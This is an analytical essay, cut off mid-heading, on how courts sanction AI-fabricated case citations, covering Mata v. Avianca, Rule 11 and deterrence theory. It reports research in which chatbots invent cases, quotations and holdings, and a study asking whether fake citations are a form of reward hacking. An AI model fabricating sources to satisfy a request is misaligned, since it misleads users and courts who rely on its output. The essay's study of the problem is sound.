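# From guidance to sanctions: how courts and regulators respond to AI-fabricated material, and when escalation deters

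## Fabricated material in court filings and the powers courts have to respond

A fabricated citation is a reference in a court filing to a case, a quotation or a holding (the point of law that a case decided) that does not exist. Courts in the United States, England and Canada decide disputes partly by following earlier decisions, so lawyers cite past cases to support the ruling they want, giving the volume and page where the judge and the opposing side can read them. Invented cases used to be rare, but since 2023 lawyers and self-represented litigants (people who conduct a case without a lawyer) have used AI chatbots to draft filings and submitted them unchecked. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations.

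Many courts first responded to AI-fabricated material with guidance (notices and practice directions that carry no set penalty) and have since moved to sanctions such as fines, suspensions and dismissals. Agencies that police AI-generated images, audio and video have made similar moves. Whether heavier penalties change what people do is disputed. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, argues that they have so far failed to change behavior in the US federal courts. Whether penalties deter depends largely on how the false citations come about and what the person who filed them knew.

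### Why a language model invents cases that look real

A language model learns from a very large body of text which words are likely to follow others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this produces falsehoods even when the training text contains none. A model can learn spelling from examples and apply it to new words because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date appeared in the training text once or never, the model can only produce a plausible date.

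Their proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. For a model after its first stage of training,

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities put a statement in the wrong group when used to sort an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, |E| is the number that are erroneous, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If δ is also small, a model that cannot distinguish right dates from wrong ones must often write wrong ones. In a simplified case, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

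Case citations nearly all have the same form: two parties, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. But which numbers belong to which parties is arbitrary, and few texts repeat them unless the case is famous. We should therefore expect models to get the form right and the content wrong.

Academic references show the same unevenness. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 produce 100 computer science references. Fifteen were fully correct, 17 matched no known paper, and 68 described a real paper with some details wrong. Titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than journals, volumes and page numbers, which were correct only for highly cited papers. In medicine, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models typically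 gave the correct first author but made up the co-authors.

Later training, which turns the raw model into an assistant, could in principle teach it to admit uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails to do so because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than an admission of ignorance. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the effect of asking for sources by putting 900 questions, a third of them on US federal case law, to twelve freely downloadable models, some raw and some trained as assistants. In the assistants, a request for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation from 34 to 74 percent. In the raw models, which seldom cite anything, the share fell from 9 percent to under 1. Asking for citations also produced more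 fabrication than asking for a longer answer, by 28 percentage points. Naboulsi does not treat this as proof that rewards in training are the cause, since models that were simply following instructions would produce the same pattern. The experiment also included none of the leading commercial models.

A search tool helps only when the model uses it. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) conjectures that models trained to look up sources keep citing when search is off and invent what they would have retrieved, though this has not yet been tested. Products built on real legal databases can also fail. Rodriguez describes a California lawyer who relied on one and was sanctioned in 2025 over a fake case.

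### Five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues sort the errors in real filings into five kinds. The plainest is the non-existent case, such as "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a litigant in Nevada cited. With a mismatched name, the name and the reference belong to different cases. A lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." with a database number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A wrong-page error cites the right case but the wrong page; in an example that Liu and colleagues constructed, the citation gives page 511 instead of 514. An altered quotation attributes words to a court that it did not write. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two*, for example, quoted a sentence that does not appear in the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO*. The last kind is the misstated holding. A lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* cited a real Pennsylvania decision for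 a rule about proving the exact content of a defamatory statement, but the decision does not address that subject.

Anyone with access to a legal database can catch the first two kinds in about a minute. To catch the other three, someone has to open the case and read it. Software can't yet do this reliably. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, search tools, and it found only 53 percent of the wrong pages they had planted.

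A misstated holding can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary legal error. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. The 30-day rule is real, but an answer that relies on it would be wrong because the period is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Lawyers made mistakes like this long before chatbots, and US courts do not punish a statement of law merely because it is incorrect. An invented case is easier to deal with because whether a case exists does not depend on how the law is interpreted.

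### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, to dismiss the claim as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not licensed to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers Schwartz wrote. Their firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases, and Schwartz used ChatGPT, which he took to be a kind of "super search engine".

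According to Judge Castel's sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for filing suit, and the answer cited no cases. He then typed "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and the chatbot made some up, much as one would expect from Naboulsi's experiment.

LoDuca filed the brief on March 1 without reading any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca told the court that it could not find most of them, and listed seven. Neither lawyer withdrew anything. Castel could not find them either, and on April 11 and 12 he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions, warning in the first order that failure to comply would end the case. LoDuca got an extension by falsely claiming to be on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 LoDuca filed what he presented as eight of the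 nine decisions, several only as excerpts. One, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", carried the names of three real judges, one of whom sat on a different court, and a docket number that belonged to another case. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and its facts changed partway through from a suit over a man's death to a complaint by a man whom the airline had refused to let board.

On May 4 Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. On May 25 the lawyers finally disclosed that ChatGPT was the source. They admitted that six of the decisions were fake. Schwartz testified that he had looked for "Varghese", failed to find it and cited it anyway, because it had not occurred to him that the program could invent a case.

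Castel's order of June 22, 2023 made the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty. It also required them to send his opinion to Mata and to every judge falsely named as an author of the fake cases. Castel began his reasons with the harms such fakes cause: they waste the opponent's money and the court's time, deprive the client of real arguments, attach real judges' names to nonsense, and give future litigants a pretext to doubt genuine rulings. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found bad faith partly because LoDuca had signed and filed the brief without any inquiry, and partly because of what both lawyers did after Avianca's reply and the judge's own orders had alerted them. Had they owned up at that stage, Castel wrote, the record "would look quite different". He kept the penalty low because the law required the least severe sanction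 that would deter these lawyers and others like them. He believed their remorse, noted the bad publicity and the training their firm had arranged, and thought a repeat unlikely. Rodriguez notes that Castel dismissed Mata's claim as out of time the same day.

### What a court can do, and who bears it

The measures below run roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Measure | What the court does | Who bears it |
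|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells everyone who files what it expects, with no set penalty | No one in particular |
| Warning | Tells a named filer that a repeat may bring a sanction | The lawyer |
| Order to explain | Demands a written or sworn account of the filing | The lawyer |
| Costs | Makes one side pay the other's legal expenses | The client, unless the court orders the lawyer to pay personally |
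| Fine | Orders a payment to the court | The lawyer, often with the firm |
| Struck filing | Disregards the document | Mainly the client, who loses the arguments in it |
| Removal from the case | Bars the lawyer from acting further in it | The lawyer; the client must find another |
| Referral | Reports the lawyer to a professional body, which can suspend or expel | The lawyer |
| Contempt | Punishes defiance or deception of the court, in serious cases with prison | Whoever committed it |
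| Dismissal | Ends the claim | The client |

These sanctions do not follow a strict order of severity. Costs orders rank below fines because they compensate rather than punish, but they can be much larger. The individual fines that Rodriguez compiled from federal cases ranged from $250 to $7,500, while one award of legal fees was $85,567.75. A referral to a professional body has no immediate financial penalty but may end a lawyer's career. The harshest sanction falls on the client, who probably never saw the brief, so judges have good reason not to impose it when the lawyer is at fault. Self-represented litigants bear any sanction themselves, but courts cannot refer them to a professional body or remove their lawyer.

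### Rule 11 and its counterparts

In US federal courts, the usual basis for a sanction is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer or unrepresented litigant must sign every paper filed, and Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign without considering what it means. The signer certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law. The duty continues after signing, so a lawyer who learns that a case is fake and leaves it in a pending motion breaches the rule.

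Courts can impose sanctions under Rule 11 in two ways. If the opposing party asks for them, it must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper and so avoid sanctions. If the filer does neither, the judge asks whether the filing was objectively unreasonable, whatever the filer believed, and may make the filer pay the legal fees it caused. If the court acts on its own initiative, it orders the filer to explain the filing, which is known as an order to show cause. The filer then has no 21-day period to correct the paper, and any money goes to the court, not the opponent. To compensate, some appeal courts require worse conduct before a judge can impose sanctions this way. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith; the Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh require something "akin to contempt"; most of the others still ask whether the filing was objectively unreasonable.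 The standard matters because judges have generally raised AI fabrications themselves, as Rodriguez found. In either case, the rule forbids fining a represented client for the lawyer's bad legal argument.

Rodriguez would abolish the 21-day withdrawal period for invented cases, apply the reasonable-lawyer test throughout and let judges award fees on their own initiative. The Second Circuit adopted its stricter test because it worried that lawyers with no chance to withdraw a filing might hold back bold but legitimate arguments. That worry has little force when the cited case does not exist, because nobody needs protection for relying on it. The 21-day period is easier to defend because it rewards lawyers for retracting promptly, which those before Castel failed to do.

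English judges can order lawyers to personally pay costs wasted by their conduct, under section 51(6) of the Senior Courts Act 1981. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* reports such an order, and a referral to the regulators, over five fictitious cases cited in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), although the judge could not determine whether AI had produced them. Judges in Canadian provinces have similar powers. Ontario's rule 57.07, for example, allows a judge to make a lawyer personally pay costs wasted through negligence or other default.

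### Ignorance, carelessness and deceit

Courts in Ontario can impose a penalty for negligence, but a judge in New York acting on their own initiative must find bad faith. The same filing can therefore be penalized in Ontario but not in New York.

An ignorant filer does not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Schwartz said he had not known this, and in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, that was not absurd. Liu and colleagues cite later decisions in which courts recognised that self-represented litigants often do not know it either, and lack the databases to check.

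A careless filer fails to check citations that he knows, or should know, need checking. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), which Rodriguez discusses, a lawyer filed three invented cases that came from his client, Michael Cohen. The lawyer believed another lawyer had found them. The judge thought this was at most "extreme carelessness" and imposed no sanction under the Second Circuit's standard for matters a judge raises himself.

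Deceit includes knowingly letting a court rely on a false citation. It also includes conscious avoidance, where a filer is aware of a high probability that a case is fake and deliberately avoids finding out.

The line between unreasonable conduct and bad faith is less firm than it seems. Castel held that a poor inquiry may be merely unreasonable, but that LoDuca acted in bad faith by making no inquiry at all. Yet LoDuca had trusted a colleague of 25 years, and the lawyer in *Cohen* had also trusted a colleague. The clearest difference is that LoDuca still did not check after a brief and two court orders put him on notice of a problem. Schwartz, by his own account, began in ignorance, but by April 25 he had searched for "Varghese", failed to find it, and said nothing. Because a judge cannot observe a filer's state of mind at filing, what the filer does after the first warning is usually the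 best evidence of it.

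## Why escalation should deter, and when theory says it will fail

Deterrence theory fits the careless filer more easily than the ignorant one, because the careless filer gains something by not checking citations. Checking takes time that a lawyer could spend on other work, and most unchecked filings cause no trouble. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968, gave economists their standard way of thinking about such choices. On Becker's account, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Offenders need not have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits.

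For someone who treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 as no worse than a certain loss of $10, the condition for deterrence is simply

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the breach.

### What a fine has to be

In a hypothetical case, checking every citation in a brief costs $1,500 of a lawyer's time, one unchecked brief in ten contains a fake, and someone catches half of the fakes. A lawyer who skips the check then has a 5 percent chance of a penalty. A $5,000 fine has an expected cost of $250, far below the $1,500 saved, and a lawyer who cared only about money would keep skipping the check until the fine reached $30,000. The largest individual fine in Rodriguez's compilation of federal cases was $7,500.

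If the check costs only $50, a fine of $1,000 is enough.

Both prices are plausible, $50 for confirming that the cases exist and $1,500 for reading them to see whether they support the point. The same fine could therefore stop people from citing invented cases but leave misstated holdings about as common as before. Costs also vary between people. A check that costs a law firm $50 may cost a self-represented litigant with no database $1,500. If so, a court that gave such litigants a free way to look cases up would deter as much as one that multiplied its fines by thirty.

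If chatbots produced fewer fakes, there would be far less harm, but it would take larger fines to get lawyers to check their briefs. If only one unchecked brief in a hundred contained a fake, the fine needed to make even the $50 check worthwhile would rise from $1,000 to $10,000, because lawyers who skipped it would be caught less often.

In the simple formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. Becker notes that people with judicial experience generally think the chance matters more, though he found no prominent theory that explained why. The fine is only part of the penalty. If a lawyer expects to lose $25,000 of business when a sanctions opinion names him, a $5,000 fine is enough to reach the $30,000 threshold. Castel reasoned similarly when he counted bad publicity as a reason to keep the penalty in *Mata* low.

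Deterrence depends on how likely the filer thinks a penalty is. Someone who believes that a chatbot cannot invent a case puts that chance at zero, so their expected penalty is zero however large the fine.

### Persuasion first, with penalties in reserve

Becker's condition gives no reason to start gently. If a $30,000 sanction deters and a notice does not, a court might as well announce the sanction on the first day. The best-known argument against doing so is in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist. They wanted to settle a long dispute over whether businesses obey only under threat or can be persuaded. Their answer, responsive regulation, is that a regulator should start with persuasion, move to penalties only as those it regulates fail to cooperate, and ease off again when they comply.

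They draw the measures as an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, where most of the activity takes place. Above it come a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. They care more about the pyramid's shape than the specific measures, which differ from one field to another. A second pyramid applies to an industry as a whole. The state first lets the industry regulate itself, and moves towards detailed commands with automatic punishment if the industry abuses that privilege.

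Courts can escalate against an individual lawyer or across the profession. A judge who warns a lawyer and later fines the same lawyer is doing the first. A court that replaces an advisory notice with a binding standing order (a general instruction for every case before it) is doing the second, and a lawyer may then receive a heavy penalty for a first offence because the court has lost patience with the profession. The theory's arguments about fairness and cooperation fit the first kind better, because in the second the person penalised may have had no warning beyond a notice on a website.

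Regulators should begin with persuasion partly because it takes fewer resources than punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that a mining inspectorate that prosecuted every violation would spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Heavy punishment also encourages firms to look for loopholes, which regulators then close with ever more detailed rules. But the strongest argument concerns motive. In years of observing nursing home inspections, Braithwaite found managers who spent money to comply even when they knew nobody would punish them for refusing. If inspectors treat such managers as suspects, they stop trying to meet the standard and try to outwit the inspector instead. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a taxpayer called Smith, who has misread a rule in good faith. He will resist an auditor who threatens him, but is more likely to apologise and pay if the auditor assumes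 he made an honest mistake.

Persuasion may still need a credible threat behind it. Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the 5 percent was convincing.

A threat is convincing only if the regulator would actually carry it out. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly use it against anything but outrageous conduct, and the stations know this. Judges have the same difficulty with dismissal, which punishes a client for a lawyer's brief. Both therefore need intermediate penalties. Penalties that rise with delay also remove the incentive to stall. If the penalty stays the same however long a firm holds out, delay is often rational. In *Mata*,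 ten weeks passed between Avianca's reply and the lawyers' admission that ChatGPT was the source.

Ayres and Braithwaite go further and claim that the more severe a regulator's last resort, the less often it will need anything beyond persuasion. They call regulators of this type "benign big guns". Their evidence was thin. A study of 96 Australian agencies had found a group, including the central bank, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. However, the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals any better than the rest. The book also describes British water inspectors who got results by hinting at terrible consequences, although the actual fines were trivial. Any firm willing to go to court could expose that bluff.

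They cite the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, as the opposite of a benign big gun because, in their view, it handed out "flea-bite fines" with no serious penalty behind them. Small routine fines antagonise people without frightening them, and people may even come to treat them as the price of breaking the rules. A court that answered every invented case with a fine of a few hundred dollars would run the same risk.

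### The game between regulator and firm

The pyramid's strategy comes from game theory. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, asked why a profit-seeking firm would ever cooperate with a lenient inspector instead of taking advantage. His example is air pollution. Each year the firm complies or evades, and the agency enforces the rules either flexibly or to the letter. The table gives the firm's yearly cost and the pollution removed.

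| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2 million; 100 tons removed | Firm pays $4 million; 125 tons removed |
| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1 million; 50 tons removed | Firm pays $3 million; 75 tons removed |

Scholz based the top left and bottom right cells loosely on two California cases, and the remaining cells are hypothetical. In one case, the firm and the agency agreed on a change to production that cut emissions more cheaply than the equipment the law required. In the other, the firm and the agency fought for years, and the firm ended up with the smallest device the law allowed, run as badly as it could get away with.

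Played once, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Evading saves the firm $1 million whatever the agency does, and strictness removes an extra 25 tons whatever the firm does. So the firm evades and the agency is strict, which costs the firm $3 million and removes 75 tons, although both would prefer $2 million and 100 tons.

Now let them meet every year, and let the agency play tit-for-tat: it is flexible in the first year, and after that it is strict if the firm evaded the year before and flexible if the firm complied. Write w for the weight that the firm gives to next year's costs compared with this year's. It combines ordinary discounting of the future with the chance that there will be another round at all. In millions of dollars, the firm's total costs are

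always comply: 2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2 / (1 − w)

always evade: 1 + 3w + 3w² + … = 1 + 3w / (1 − w).

Complying is cheaper whenever w is above 0.5. Scholz shows that the same threshold applies to a firm that alternates between complying and evading, and to one that has already evaded and is considering a return to compliance. He put w at about 0.8 for an average industrial company, at which complying costs $10 million in total and evading costs $13 million. For a firm that barely expects to see the agency again, with w at 0.2, complying costs $2.5 million and evading costs $1.75 million. The argument appealed strongly to Ayres and Braithwaite because it doesn't rely on a sense of duty, which means that regulators should treat calculating and conscientious firms the same way.

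Forgiveness matters as much as retaliation in the strategy. Permanently blacklisting every evader would deter first offences but leave blacklisted firms no reason to improve. Scholz also found that the size of a sanction matters less than the gap between what cooperative and uncooperative firms pay. In a second example, with different figures and no sanctions, the threshold for w was 0.67. He then added a $1,000 sanction that fell by $150 for firms that had complied and by $450 when the agency enforced leniently, and the threshold dropped to 0.24. Raising the $1,000 without changing the two reductions would not have affected the threshold.

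A court fine therefore does nothing to encourage confession if it is the same for lawyers who confess and lawyers who lie. Judges appear to recognize this. Sterne Kessler's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings and Orders*, a law firm's review of 2025 sanctions, reports that courts seemed harsher on lawyers who denied obvious AI use and milder on those who were open and apologetic.

A single court case also has several rounds, including the brief, the reply to the opponent's complaint, and the answer to the judge's order. Tit-for-tat can therefore influence a litigant who will never appear in court again. Within one case, however, it deters only persistence, because the fabricated citation is already on file before the judge can respond.

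### Making weak fines work harder

Economists had noticed that American firms often obeyed environmental rules even when inspections were rare and fines low, which Becker's condition cannot easily explain. In 1988 Winston Harrington proposed a model in which a regulator gets more compliance from small fines by treating past offenders differently. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) gave the model numerical values in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*.

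The regulator sorts firms into two groups. Those in the lenient group have a 20 percent chance of an inspection each period and pay a fine of 50 if the inspector finds a violation. Those in the strict group have a 50 percent chance and pay 300. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has a 90 percent chance of moving back. Complying costs 200 a period in either group.

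Firms in the strict group should comply even though, on Becker's condition, the expected fines of 10 in the lenient group and 150 in the strict one are too low to make any firm do so. Each period of compliance gives them a 45 percent chance of returning to the lenient group, where violations carry the lower expected fine. Suppose a firm in the strict group always expects a 90 percent chance of another period. Its total expected cost is about 877 if it complies whenever it is in that group, and 1,500 if it never complies. Economists call this added incentive to comply leverage, though an awkward consequence is that firms in good standing are the ones that violate the rules.

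Harrington's scheme has an obvious counterpart in a court that checks every citation from a lawyer with a previous sanction and fines the next offence more heavily. But the numbers also expose what the scheme depends on:

- It needs a shared record. If each judge treats the lawyer as a newcomer, the lawyer never enters the strict group, and cheating costs an expected 10 a period for ever.
- It needs repeat players. Once a firm in the strict group gives the next period less than about half the weight of the present one, complying stops being worthwhile.
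- It needs a way back. Cut the chance of release from 90 percent to 10, and complying costs about 1,737 against 1,500 for never complying, so the firm gives up.

The last of these is a reason against purely permanent punishments. A sanctions opinion that stays forever at the top of search results for a lawyer's name may deter others, but it leaves that lawyer with less to gain from behaving well afterwards.

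Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 undergraduates, who chose in each period whether to comply or violate for small sums of money. Under the incentives just described, they complied 63 percent of the time in the strict group and 11 percent in the lenient one. The model predicted the direction of the difference correctly, but it called for rates of 100 percent and zero. A more basic worry is that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumption that all firms are identical and have known compliance costs, and may not hold without it, as Raymond (1999) shows in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*. Filers differ greatly from one another. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation for the original puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some breaches to win compliance on others. Similarly, a judge might overlook a wrong page number in a brief whose author had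 promptly withdrawn an invented case.

### People who do not know, and people who will not be back

All of these models assume that people know when they are in breach. Schwartz, at least when he first used ChatGPT, did not. The usual reply is that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance, and the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* argues that hundreds of decisions have by now alerted the profession. But lawyers do not necessarily absorb published warnings. *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* quotes Katherine Forrest, who chairs the AI group at the law firm Paul Weiss, describing lawyers who still file unchecked research as "overly trusting".

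Excessive trust is harder to correct than ignorance. Suppose a lawyer knows that chatbots invent cases but believes it happens in one brief in a hundred, when the true figure is one in ten. If half of the fakes are caught, the lawyer sees a $5,000 fine as an expected cost of $25 per brief, and even the $50 check looks like a waste. At the true rate the expected cost is $250, so the fine is five times larger than it needs to be to justify the check. Guidance on how often the tools fail would therefore change such filers' behavior more than a heavier fine would, though many of them may first hear of the problem through news of a heavy fine. Self-represented litigants have no professional press or compulsory training, so it remains believable that they don't know chatbots invent cases.

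Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails against a determined profit-seeker whom the regulator will meet only once, such as a traveller who breaks a foreign country's customs rules. They add that punishing every such person is too expensive, and would reserve punishment for serious cases. Infrequent contact has a similar but smaller effect. Scholz cites a count of 1,515 sites per OSHA inspector and 77 per inspector in the Food and Drug Administration's food processing and storage division, and thinks the difference helps explain why OSHA was less cooperative.

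Two things weaken the objection in court. The first is general deterrence, the effect of a penalty on others who learn of it. The person fined may never file again, but thousands of lawyers may read about the fine. The second is the licence to practise. A lawyer may appear before a given judge only once, but a professional body can still deal with that lawyer repeatedly over a career, provided that judges report what they find. Neither has much effect on litigants whose current case is the only one they will ever have. For them, the theory gives little reason to expect heavier fines to work, and better reason to expect results from a warning on the form everyone must complete before filing.

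### Grave harms and uneven judges

In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008), two legal scholars at the London School of Economics, object that a regulator facing a potentially catastrophic risk cannot start with a friendly letter and escalate from there. It may have to start near its most severe sanctions. This seems plainly right, but it applies to few fabricated citations, because the opposing lawyer usually has a chance to look for the case before the judge rules. The risk is greater where the opponent has no lawyer, or where someone's liberty depends on the ruling. Synthetic media can also do damage faster. A fake recording of a candidate released on the eve of an election will have had its effect before a warning letter arrives.

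Inconsistency is a more ordinary failing and, for courts, probably a more serious one. Tit-for-tat assumes a single player who reliably retaliates, but a lawyer faces many judges, who differ in temper and in the standard of fault they apply. In the worked example, if only half of the judges who learn of a fake impose a fine, the chance of a penalty falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and the fines needed to deter double, to $2,000 for the cheap check and $60,000 for the expensive one. The Second Circuit also lowers the chance of a penalty by requiring bad faith when a judge acts unprompted, which exempts merely careless filers from such fines.

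Ayres and Braithwaite, however, think that a regulator with many possible sanctions gains from being hard to predict, because a firm that cannot calculate its likely penalty may overestimate it. This helps less once lawyers can look up hundreds of sanctions decisions and see that many of the fines were small.

Baldwin and Black raise two further difficulties with the pyramid. A regulator may find it hard to return to milder measures after punishing someone, because punishment damages the relationship on which persuasion depends. And many firms do not respond to the regulator at all, because competition or the habits of their trade influence them more than any sanction. If a regulator can identify such firms in advance, starting them all at the bottom wastes effort. In the courts, an overworked solo practitioner with no research budget may keep filing unchecked briefs through several rounds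 of fines because the alternative is to turn clients away.

Their own proposal, "really responsive regulation", is that regulators should respond to five things besides whether a firm complies: how the firm operates and thinks, the institutions surrounding the regulator, how different tools interact, the regulator's own performance, and changes in any of these. The theory is hard to test, because almost any outcome could be attributed to one of the five. They acknowledge the concern that it requires more analysis than regulators have the time and money to do.

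It is more useful as a checklist, and the item on performance identifies a gap. Baldwin and Black's main example is sea fishing, where inspectors see a small fraction of landings, skippers under-report their catches and no one can determine how many offences go unseen, so British officials could not tell whether their enforcement was working. Judges are in much the same position because they know only about the fabricated citations that someone caught. A rise in that number could mean more fakes or better checking.

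### Disclosure rules backed by sanctions

A court can also back a disclosure rule with sanctions, and the models suggest why the two might work better together than apart. If there is no penalty for failing to disclose, the people who disclose their use of AI are mostly those with nothing to hide. Sanctions alone come after the harm, and only if someone notices the fabrication. When a court combines the two, the judge and the opponent can use the disclosures to decide which filings to check first, which raises the chance of detection, and having to disclose reminds filers of the risk while there is still time to check. A lawyer who has signed a statement that he verified each case can hardly claim later that he never thought to check, which matters where sanctions require proof of bad faith.

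Ropes & Gray's *New York*, part of the law firm's tracker of court rules on AI, describes Judge Broderick's standing orders on certification. A party that drafts part of a filing with generative AI must certify that it has independently reviewed and verified that part and has complied with Rule 11. Parties who omit the certificate risk sanctions or having the document struck. The orders don't require a certificate when the tool was used only for research. Schwartz got his fake cases by asking ChatGPT for case law, so a rule with this exemption might not cover the conduct that made the problem famous. One objection to all such certificates is that a signature under Rule 11 already means much the same thing. They add paperwork for the honest majority, and lawyers who sign filings without thinking can sign the certificate the same way.

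Disclosure after the fact may be the more valuable kind. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1991) shows that encouraging people to report their own breaches saves money, because the authorities do not have to find those who come forward. The penalty for those who confess must be low enough, however. A lawyer might discover a fabrication in a brief already on file and think there is an even chance that someone else will spot it. If the fine is $5,000, the expected cost of staying silent is $2,500, so the lawyer saves money by confessing only if the penalty for doing so is below $2,500. A court that fined every fabrication $5,000, whether or not the lawyer disclosed it, would give the lawyer a financial reason to keep quiet.

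### When escalation should deter

On these theories, heavier penalties should reduce fabricated citations to the extent that the following conditions hold:

1. **Knowledge.** Filers know that chatbots invent citations, have a realistic idea of how often, and know that courts punish it.
2. **Affordable checking.** The check costs less than the penalty that filers expect, once they count publicity and professional discipline as well as the fine.
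3. **Detection.** Someone catches a large share of the fakes, and soon.
4. **Reward for candour.** Filers who correct the record promptly fare clearly better than those who conceal or persist.
5. **A future and a record.** Filers expect to appear again, before judges or professional bodies that can see their past offences.
6. **Consistency.** Judges treat similar conduct alike, and have penalties between a warning and professional ruin that they are willing to use.
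7. **A way back.** Those who have paid a penalty can regain good standing by complying.
8. **Reparable harm.** A first breach does damage that the court can still undo, so that starting gently is safe.

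## Canada, England and Wales, where courts began with guidance

On December 20, 2023, six months after Judge Castel fined the lawyers in *Mata*, the Federal Court of Canada published a notice on AI. The court reviews federal government decisions, many on immigration. Its chief justice, Paul Crampton, wanted litigants to disclose machine-written text, so anyone who used AI to create new content in a document had to declare it in the first paragraph. Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024) gives the suggested wording: "Artificial intelligence (AI) was used to generate content in this document." The court set no penalty for omitting the declaration.

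Some lawyers were unhappy with the rule. Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure* reports that the Canadian Bar Association had asked for a wider and longer consultation. In a post written the same day, *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, Sookman accepted that courts had good reason to worry about invented cases but was not convinced that a declaration was needed where a person had checked the output.

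The court tried to make declarations easier. Its revised notice of May 7, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), allowed parties to limit the declaration to particular paragraphs. The court also promised not to hold a declaration, in itself, against the person who made it.

### Two declarations

By November 2024 the Federal Court had received two declarations of AI use, one in English and one in French. Justice Alan Diner, who chaired the court's technology committee, gave that figure in a video that the court posted on YouTube on November 1, along with a French video by Justice Sébastien Grammond. Schmitz (2024), in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*, reports that the court expected 24,000 cases that year, four times the usual number before the pandemic. If AI had written part of the filings in just one case in a hundred,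 the court should have received about 200 declarations by then, and the two it received would be about 1 percent of those owed.

Ignorance of the notice probably explains some of this. The first lawyer whom the court ordered to pay for failing to declare AI use did not mention the notice even when defending himself. Others may have read it and thought it did not cover them. Diner told viewers that grammar checkers and legal research software fell outside the rule, but that anyone who asks generative AI for the leading cases must declare it, even after confirming that every case exists. Some research products now run on generative AI, so a lawyer could honestly be unsure whether they had to declare using them.

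Incentives probably mattered more. Diner explained that a declaration is meant to let the judges, their clerks and above all the opposing lawyer check the document more closely. Declaring therefore invites scrutiny, and the May 2024 assurance did not change that because it covered only what judges would infer. Staying silent carried little risk unless a citation turned out to be fake, since nobody has much reason to question a competent brief that cites real cases.

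The rule also made a missing declaration hard to interpret, because the filer might have used no AI or might have concealed it. Ontario's civil courts avoid this problem by requiring lawyers to certify that every authority in a written argument is authentic, however they found it, so an argument without a certificate visibly breaks the rule.

### From a $100 order to solicitor-client costs

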